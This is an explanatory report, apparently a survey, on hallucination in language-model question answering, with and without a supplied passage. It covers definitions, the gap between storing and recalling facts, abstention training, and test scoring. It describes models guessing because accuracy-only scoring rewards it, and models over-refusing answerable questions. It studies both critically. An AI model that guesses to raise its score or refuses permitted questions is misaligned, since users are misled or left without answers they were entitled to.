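# Hallucination in question answering with and without a supplied context, and whether training models to stay within their own knowledge reduces it

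## What counts as a hallucination with and without a context

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It will usually answer a question whether or not it can do so correctly, and a made-up answer reads much like a correct one. Such output is usually called hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) applies the term to content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis.

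That definition covers several different faults, which question answering helps to distinguish. In general question answering (often called "closed-book"), the model receives only the question, and it hallucinates when it answers without knowing the fact. In contextual question answering, the model also receives a passage and has to answer from it, so it can make up an answer simply because the passage does not contain the fact. Some researchers who train models against the second failure report that the training also reduces the first. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as a hallucination in each setting.

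### Where an answer comes from

Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a model. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. The weights come to hold a good deal of factual information. Parametric knowledge is what a model can supply from its weights without consulting any text. The base model is the model at the end of pre-training.

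A context is text that the model receives along with the question. The user may paste it in, or search software may look through a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and give the model the best few. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The retrieved passages may not contain the answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft. For 9% of the questions that the wiki could answer, the five passages their search software returned did not include the relevant one.

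After pre-training, developers train the model further, usually with a mix of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Preference training takes a better and a worse answer to the same question and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any of these methods can teach abstention, or declining to answer. Thakur and colleagues tested, among other models, Trust-Align and Abstain-R1. Trust-Align had learned by preference training to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. Abstain-R1 had learned by reinforcement learning to reply "I don't know" and name the missing information.

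### What to check an answer against

There are three standards by which to judge an answer, and they can disagree.

- Factual accuracy is agreement of the answer with the world.
- Context-faithfulness is agreement with the supplied context, whether or not the context is true.
- Faithfulness to parametric knowledge means asserting what the model's weights support and not asserting what they do not, whether or not the stored belief is true.

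Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta, use questions about the Olympic Games to show how the standards differ. A model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By December 2024 the correct answer was Paris, but they do not count Tokyo as a hallucination because it agrees with the model's training data. In their next example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true, but they count it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. A third model describes the novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. This is also a hallucination, because no training data could support the answer.

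The internal standard in those examples is the training data, which is not quite the same as the weights, because a model may not absorb every fact in its training text. One of the tests in *HalluLens* draws its questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that advanced models have trained on it, and Bang and colleagues hold that an ideal model should answer all of them without refusing. If the standard is the weights, a model that never absorbed a fact is right to abstain. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use this second standard in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They study hallucination relative to what a model knows before fine-tuning, which they estimate by prompting it repeatedly.

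The established vocabulary does not match the three standards. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers in summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. That work led to two terms, both defined by comparing the output with a context: intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it and may be true.

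Later definitions changed the meaning of "extrinsic". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) follows Bang and colleagues in calling a statement extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data and the context can neither support nor refute it. Its two examples are hard to reconcile. One is the claim that "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", which is made up and so is a hallucination by any standard. The other is a summary of an article about an Ebola vaccine, to which the model has added that China started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. The article doesn't mention this, but it is true and would appear many times in recent training data, so it counts as a hallucination only when compared with the article.

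A second division, between factuality and faithfulness, has the same problem. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) defines a factuality hallucination as a departure from known facts about the world, and a faithfulness hallucination as a departure from the input, the user's instructions or the answer's own logic. A factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic, so the two divisions overlap. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) object that factuality and faithfulness conflate the source of an error with the criterion for judging it. In their example, the context gives 2001 as the founding year of Google and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. They claim that the division would count any true answer as faithful. This seems overstated, since the survey's definition of faithfulness has no such rule and the answer would be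 unfaithful under it. *HalluLens* makes a better objection, that neither category covers whether an answer agrees with what the model itself learned.

Liu and colleagues propose that test designers state their assumptions instead of arguing over types of hallucination. The designers specify a reference world $W$ that fixes what is true, a view $V$ of the part of that world the model can see, and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. They then split the answer to an input $x$ into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and a function $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ labels each claim $c$ true, false or unknown. The answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference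 world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

This scheme settles much, but the two camps still disagree on the third standard. In general question answering, Liu and colleagues judge answers against real-world facts, even when those facts conflict with the model's memory, so they would call the answer "Tokyo" a hallucination, while Bang and colleagues would call it honest but out of date. A score for "hallucination" therefore means little unless we know which of these it measures, a point that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also makes about existing benchmarks.

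### The Harry Potter case

*Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) gives an example of an answer that counts as a hallucination under one standard but not the other. The context is a short passage about the epilogue of the last Harry Potter novel. It gives the epilogue's title, "Nineteen Years Later", the date of the scene, 1 September 2017, and details of the characters' marriages and number of children. The question is what year the Harry Potter books first came out. The instructions tell the model to use only the context and to reply "Not Provided" if the context is insufficient.

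Llama 2, an open model from Meta, answered 1997 and presented the date as coming from the passage. Its explanation was that the epilogue takes place in 2017, nineteen years after the events of the final book, that the final book appeared in 1997, and that the books therefore first came out in 1997.

Judged against real-world facts, the answer is right because the first book appeared in 1997, but the explanation is wrong because the final book appeared in 2007. The arithmetic is also wrong, since nineteen years before 2017 is 1998. That year is a date in the story and has no bearing on when the books were published.

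The answer fails when judged against the context, because the passage contains no publication date and the instructions called for "Not Provided". With the passage as the only reference, the claim "the books first came out in 1997" would be unknown rather than false under the scheme of Liu and colleagues. The accompanying claim that the passage supplies the date is false. Li and colleagues describe the model as having incorrectly claimed that the books came out in 1997, which is fair in that the model broke its instructions, but misleadingly suggests that the year is wrong.

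It is harder to tell whether the answer was faithful to the model's parametric knowledge. Most likely, the date came from the weights and the model then attached a justification to it. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) similarly infers that a model probably drew on memory when it answers correctly although the retrieved documents lack the answer. A single answer could still be luck, so checking would require asking Llama 2 the same question several times with no passage.

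After the tuning that Li and colleagues propose, the model replied "Not Provided" and explained that the passage mentions only the epilogue and the nineteen years. This reply is correct under the instructions, but for a user who only wanted the date, it would be an over-refusal, an abstention on a question the model could have answered correctly. The reply is not evidence either way about the third standard, because it accurately describes the passage without asserting or denying anything stored in the model's weights.

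### Four cases and the instruction that decides between them

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into four cases, according to whether the model's weights hold the answer and whether the context does. It counts a question as within the system's knowledge if either source can answer it, so in this setting the model should abstain only when neither can. A stricter instruction, like the one in the Harry Potter example, changes the right behaviour in one of the four cases.

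| Fact in the weights | Context | Right behaviour if outside knowledge is allowed | Right behaviour if only the context is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Sufficient | Answer | Answer from the context |
| Yes | Insufficient | Answer from parametric knowledge | Abstain |
| No | Sufficient | Answer from the context | Answer from the context |
| No | Insufficient | Abstain | Abstain |

The Harry Potter question belongs in the second row, if Llama 2 had memorized the date. For every question in this row, a change of instruction turns a good answer into a bad one. The number of such questions varies with the model and the subject. Sun and colleagues retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the row contained 40 of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard question set, and 1,109 of 11,313 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For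 the 13-billion-parameter version, the TriviaQA figure was 1,978, since the larger model could answer more from memory. The last row, where neither source helps, contained about a third of the questions in both sets for the smaller model.

Thakur and colleagues show how much the wording of the instruction matters. They gave several current models Minecraft questions, each with the single passage that their search software ranked highest. When told to answer only from the passage, the models declined 93–99% of the questions that couldn't be answered from the wiki, but also 33–78% of those that could. When the instruction allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions. Many of the extra refusals under the stricter instruction were correct responses to it, because the passage was the one the question was based on only 46% of the time. An evaluator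 who ignored the instruction would have recorded them as over-refusals.

In the last row, where neither source supports an answer, a model may still guess correctly, and a measure of factual accuracy would count that answer as correct. Sun and colleagues instead rank "I don't know" above the true answer for this row in their preference training, arguing that rewarding correct answers without evidence may encourage speculation. In the other three rows, they rank the true answer above "I don't know" to discourage over-refusal. *ERA* (2026) uses the same four cases and also treats the true answer as one to reject when it would be a lucky guess. A model trained this way may therefore become more faithful to what it knows while giving fewer correct answers.

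Not every refusal is an abstention. Thakur and colleagues asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The wiki first documented this item in July 2025, after they had frozen their copy. The answer is 4. Gemma 4 31B replied, correctly, that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that no such item exists in the game and that it would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without retrieval, answered 8. Thakur and colleagues count only Gemma's reply as an abstention. Qwen's reply makes a claim that the model had no way to verify, even though it may sound cautious.

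The table is also based on the assumption that the context is true. The document that puts the Olympics on Mars is false, but it contains enough information to answer its question, and a model instructed to use only the context should answer "Mars". An instruction that allows both the context and the model's own knowledge needs a rule for which to use when they conflict.

### The claim under test

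Li and colleagues tuned models to recognise when a context is insufficient and to follow the instruction to say so. They report that this reduced wrong answers in contextual question answering. They also claim that such tuning makes a model more faithful to its parametric knowledge, and so reduces hallucination in general question answering. This report tests that broader claim. They say the model acquires a "metacapacity", a general ability to recognise uncertainty with or without a context.

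Contextual and general question answering both use the terms "known" and "unknown" questions, which can hide how big the step from one to the other is. In contextual question answering, a question is known if the context answers it and unknown if it does not. In general question answering, a question is known if the model can answer it from its weights. A model can sort questions in the first sense by comparing them with the supplied passage. To sort them in the second sense, it has only whatever signal there is in its weights about their reliability. The two abilities might share a mechanism, which is the idea of a metacapacity, but the first does not imply the second. Liu and colleagues point out that a model may improve on tests of faithfulness to a document and get worse on tests of factual accuracy.

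Fewer false answers in general question answering would not prove that a model has become more faithful to its parametric knowledge either. A model that abstains more often on all questions, including ones it could have answered, will make fewer false statements. As Bang and colleagues observe, abstention prevents hallucinated content without adding any knowledge. To show greater faithfulness, researchers have to establish what the model knew before tuning, then check that the new abstentions fall mostly on questions it could not answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the knowledge Llama 2 acquired in pre-training, and that their tuning data may overlap with it.

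## How missing or unreachable knowledge produces wrong answers in general question answering

In general question answering, a wrong answer can arise in three ways. The model may never have stored the fact. It may have stored the fact but be unable to recall it when someone asks. Or it may give the right answer under one prompt and a wrong answer under another. A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot separate these cases, but they call for different behaviour. A model that never stored the fact should abstain. If it could have recalled the fact, abstaining prevents the error but also gives up a correct answer. (Fine-tuning can introduce further errors, which a later section covers.)

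### Facts never stored and facts out of reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often 13 models lacked a fact and how often they stored it but could not recall it. Because the weights of commercial models such as GPT-5 were not available, the study defined both storage and knowledge by the answers a model gives.

Each fact in their test links two things that a Wikipedia article mentions. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. A direct question asks for whichever the article mentions later, in this case Paterson. A reverse question gives Paterson's name and asks for the band.

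To test whether a model has stored the fact, or "encoded" it, they give the model the article's text up to just before Paterson's name. In one version, the model continues the text. In the other, it answers a direct question that replaces the unfinished sentence. The text does not contain the answer, but it closely resembles what the model probably saw in pre-training. To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask four questions without the article: the direct and the reverse question, each in the article's wording and in everyday wording.

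The model generates eight responses to every prompt, and a second model grades them. The grade of a prompt $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct responses and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct and unclassifiable responses do not count. The two definitions are then:

- A model encodes a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two encoding prompts.
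- A model knows a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four questions.

They ask the four questions with and without "thinking", which means letting the model generate intermediate text before its final answer. They never allow thinking in the encoding test, because a model might then work out an answer that it had not stored. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it, even with thinking.
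- Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: the model has not encoded the fact but knows it with thinking. It may have reasoned from other facts or guessed well, or the encoding test may have missed the fact.

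The test set, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six above and multiple-choice versions of the last four. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
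| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). With thinking, the figures fell to 11% and 12%. The smallest Gemma model had not encoded most of the facts. In the 12-billion-parameter version, encoding failures and recall failures each accounted for about a third. The Llama 2 models that Sun and colleagues tested are similar in size, so both causes probably matter for them too.

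In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. The facts take only one step to state, so there is little to derive. The models' answers also became more consistent, which would not happen if thinking only made their guesses more varied. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, more often got at least one of eight responses right but were less often right consistently.

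Recall failed most often on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the first group and only 63.3% in the second. Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so models could often recognise an answer they could not produce.

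Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but a single failure in four means it doesn't count as known. A model that can name Love and Money's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist therefore does not know the fact under this definition, even though most people who asked about the band would get a correct answer. With thinking off, GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts by the full definition, compared with 82.9% on direct questions alone.

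The choice of Wikipedia also makes a high encoding rate more likely. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that models were likely to have encoded, and they chose Wikipedia because developers probably prioritise it in pre-training. Even the least-viewed pages are part of Wikipedia. The 95–98% figure would probably be lower for facts from local newspapers or specialist manuals, where missing knowledge could again be the main cause of error.

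For about a fifth of the facts, GPT-5 could answer all four questions only with thinking. Whether those questions count as known, and so whether "I don't know" is an over-refusal, depends on whether the model had a chance to think first. The models seldom abstained, since fewer than 5% of responses were partly correct, unattempted or impossible to check. They were prompted to give only a short answer, which may have discouraged abstention.

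### Errors on facts the model can recall

A model may answer a question correctly repeatedly and then get it wrong when the text around the question changes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B), using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They first worked out which questions each model could answer. They showed the model three example questions with answers, asked the test question and collected six answers. For one answer the model chose the most probable word at each step, and for the other five they allowed some randomness. If all six matched the reference answer, they counted the model as having the knowledge. If none matched, they counted it as lacking the knowledge. Only 3–5% of the questions fell in between. The models gave six correct answers to about two thirds of the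 TriviaQA questions and about a third of those from Natural Questions. (There are other ways to test knowledge, which a later section compares.)

They then asked the questions that each model had answered correctly all six times, with a single example and one of four kinds of introduction:

- Truthful: an instruction to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based."
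- Persona: text in a particular voice, such as that of a hesitant user asking for help.
- Alice-Bob: a story with deliberate typing errors, in which Bob only has to pass a hard test and does better to guess than to leave a blank.
- Realistic: ordinary requests for help and carefully written instructions, which human annotators rated as neutral.

The models now gave wrong answers to 4–6% of these questions in TriviaQA and 7–14% in Natural Questions. The Alice-Bob story, which openly encourages guessing, usually caused slightly more errors than the other prompts. Llama got 13.9% of the Natural Questions items wrong after that story, 11.9% after an instruction to be truthful and 10.6% after a realistic prompt. It had originally answered "Polar bear" when asked for the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

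Simhi and colleagues used steering to check that errors made despite knowledge differed from those due to missing knowledge. Steering shifts a model's internal activations away from the pattern typical of wrong answers and towards the pattern typical of right ones. It adds no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of those due to missing knowledge. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

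There is no sharp line between these errors and failures of recall. A model that answers one prompt correctly six times can recall the fact under that prompt, but it might still fail the four questions in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording the questions made no significant difference to overall performance, but individual answers can switch from right to wrong even when the total stays the same. Some of the switches in Simhi and colleagues' experiment may also be due to the drop from three examples to one.

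Many of these errors would be hard for a model to avoid by abstaining when unsure, because 9–43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. One measure was the probability the model gave to the first word or word-piece of its answer. Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for high certainty at the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

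Larger models can also fail to use facts they can recall. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. The model must choose the right scientist without searching the web. In separate prompts, it answers two probe questions about the deciding fact, one for each scientist.

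Error rates on the main question ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Across the eight model settings, 36–80% of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both probes correctly. The 80% figure is for Gemini 3.1 Pro with high thinking, which made only 92 errors. It answered both probes correctly for 98% of the questions, so nearly any error it made would fall into this group.

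On questions for which a model answered both probes correctly, the error rate was 2.6% for Gemini with high thinking, 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking, and 34.5% for DeepSeek without reasoning. DeepSeek's rate on the remaining questions was 41.3%, so being able to recall both facts helped it little. More thinking reduced Claude's overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, and reasoning mode reduced DeepSeek's to 10.6%. GPT-5.2 gained little from more thinking, and Gemini did slightly worse.

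When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model setting got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong, and six of the eight made no errors. The models could therefore compare the candidates, but they had trouble when they also had to retrieve the relevant facts.

Hu and colleagues blame associations that are common in the pre-training text. Suppose a description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, and the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The text that models learn from links relativity with Einstein so often that a model may choose him despite the "not". In their mathematical account, the odds of the tempting answer $y_s$ against the correct answer $y^*$ are at least roughly

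$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{P(y_s \mid z, s)}{P(y^* \mid z, *)}$$

where $z$ is the prompt, $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are the frequencies in pre-training of the misleading association and the correct one, and the last fraction compares how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the misleading association is much more frequent, the wrong answer wins.

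The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues also could not measure the frequencies, because they had no access to the training data. They tested the simpler idea that models tend to choose the more famous scientist, and found the opposite. GPT-5.2 with high thinking chose wrongly in 13.5% of cases when the wrong candidate was not the more famous one and in 8.2% when it was. They suggest that narrower associations are responsible, such as one between a person and an award. Their evidence that models fail to use facts they can recall is much stronger than their evidence for why this happens.

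### Why a model guesses

A model that cannot produce the right answer could say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the tendency to guess to pre-training and to the way developers score models afterwards. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

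The pre-training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, so the model learns what such a statement looks like. But no pattern connects a person with a date, and if the birthday is missing from the data, the model can only produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that

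$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate when the model's probabilities are used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, on an even mix of the two. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which pre-training tends to keep small. For an unseen birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is small, while the classification error is large because the model has no information about which date is right. Its output must therefore contain many errors, even if every statement in the training data is true.

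For arbitrary facts like these, the rate of hallucination after pre-training should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result uses the number of facts seen once to estimate how many are missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

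The result applies to base models, not to every system. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. The result also assumes that the facts are random and independent. It explains errors about facts that the training data barely cover. The WikiProfile results suggest that these are a small part of the errors that the strongest models make about Wikipedia.

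Later training could teach a model to abstain, but developers choose models and methods largely by their scores on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, guessing is the better strategy.

The birthday question shows the arithmetic. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best guess is right, and let $L$ be the number of points it loses for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores 0. The expected score of answering is

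$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot L$$

which is above 0 only if $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. A model with no information about the date has $p = 1/365$. The last column of the table assumes instead that it half-remembers the date and has a 60% chance of being right.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score of a blind guess | Expected score at 60% |
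|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.995 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.989 | −0.6 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Without a penalty, even the blind guess is worth making, though 1,000 such guesses would produce only about three correct answers. The incentive to guess is much stronger for half-remembered facts, where a guess often succeeds.

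OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

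Making a model more careful can create the same conflict. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. GPT-5's score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, but its accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

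Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when wrong answers lose no points and abstain when they lose many. The models abstained more as the stated reward for abstaining rose, but not enough. Without the double-checking step, all four scored below zero under rules equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

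The experiment shows that accuracy scoring can make a useful change look harmful. It did not compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it does not establish how much of the tendency to guess comes from scoring. The arithmetic also assumes that a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A model that followed the rule would still make the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found, because its certainty would be above the threshold.

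### Current hallucination rates

Some tests do penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a set of difficult factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, from a company that tests AI models independently. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions cost nothing. It also reports a hallucination rate:

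$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This formula gives the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. On the SimpleQA figures above, the rate would be 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate among current models, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, also at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which together imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is somewhat over half. The most knowledgeable model in the test therefore still guesses on many of the relatively few questions it cannot answer.

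A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In June 2026 the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis reported was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. LFM3-1.7B, which is larger but still very small, had the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, when the test was new, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis reported that in April 2026 the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so comparing 13 with 67 probably understates the improvement.

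None of these figures separates justified abstentions from over-refusals. An abstention has the same effect on the hallucination rate whether the model never stored the fact or could have answered after more thinking.

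## How an insufficient or ignored context produces wrong answers in contextual question answering

A passage gives a model a source for its answers, but it also creates new ways to go wrong. The model may answer even when the passage does not contain the answer, or rely on memory when it does. If the passage is false or contradicts itself, even a model that reads it carefully may give an answer the user did not want.

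### Passages without the answer

Li and colleagues tested whether models detect that a passage lacks the answer. They used ASQA, a dataset that splits ambiguous questions into several narrower ones, each with its own passage. For known questions, they used 3,320 narrower questions with their own passages. They created 3,320 unknown questions by shuffling the passages so that each question came with a passage about the same topic but meant for a different question.

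One question asks who discovered and developed an explanation for the photoelectric effect in 1887. The question's original passage names Heinrich Hertz and Wilhelm Hallwachs as the discoverers that year, while the shuffled passage describes the explanation Albert Einstein proposed in 1905. A model that overlooks the date will wrongly answer "Einstein", and one that ignores the passage may answer "Hertz", which is right about the discovery. The test counts both answers as failures because the instructions call for "Not Provided", as in the Harry Potter example. The scores therefore measure how often a model answered when it should have declined, not how often its answer was false.

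The table gives results for models without the tuning that Li and colleagues propose.

| Model | Released | Known questions answered correctly (%) | Unknown questions declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 79.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 82.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 79.6 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 80.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
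| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 81.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 88.0 | 38.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2025 | 94.2 | 57.4 |

Llama 2 distinguished the two groups to some extent, since it declined only 12.2% of the known questions, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4. The Gemma 3 results show that a model that is good at finding answers in a passage can still be poor at detecting when there isn't one. The smallest version answered most of the known questions correctly but almost never declined. The 12-billion-parameter version had the highest score on known questions but declined fewer unknown ones than the older and smaller Gemma 2.

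In a variant of the test, the model gives an answer and then adds a tag, "Sufficient" or "Insufficient", and only the tag is scored. Llama 2 tagged just 29.5% of the unknown questions correctly, about half the rate at which it correctly answered "Not Provided". Self-RAG, a model trained to screen retrieved passages, tagged 74.9% of them correctly but declined only 48.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that Self-RAG can identify uncertainty but struggles to admit it. This seems too generous, because it also tagged 54% of the known questions as insufficient and may tend to produce that tag regardless of the question.

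In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) made the missing information harder to notice. They tested 18 models available by September 2024 on about 4,900 items in three tasks, covering unanswerable, inconsistent and counterfactual contexts. For the 2,400 unanswerable items, GPT-4o rewrote passages from ten existing question sets, removing the evidence for the answer and leaving most of the rest. For example, one question is whether more Dallas commuters carpooled or used public transport in 2009, but the passage gives the shares for 2015. The human annotators who checked the rewritten passages agreed more than 98% of the time.

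The instructions told the models to use only the context and to answer "unknown" if it had no relevant information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave that answer for 63.0% of the items, GPT-4o for 59.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 15.4%. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo did much better on the ASQA test, at 85.6% and 51.8%. A likely reason is that FaithEval's passages were written to answer the question and lack only the crucial detail. Scores also varied widely with the source of the questions. No model reached 25% on the items from SearchQA, while Claude reached 84% on those from BioASQ, a biomedical set. When Ming and colleagues also asked the models to explain their reasoning step by step, the scores improved, but the best was only 71.8%.

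More recent models are better at declining to answer, as the Minecraft tests by Thakur and colleagues showed. But the passages in those tests came from an ordinary search, so they may have been easier to recognise as unhelpful than a passage with one altered detail.

### Whether a useless passage is worse than none

Neither of these tests shows that the passage caused the wrong answer, since the model might have answered wrongly without it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, therefore compared models with and without retrieved passages. They define a context $C$ as sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. The answer need not be true, so software can check sufficiency without being given the right answer.

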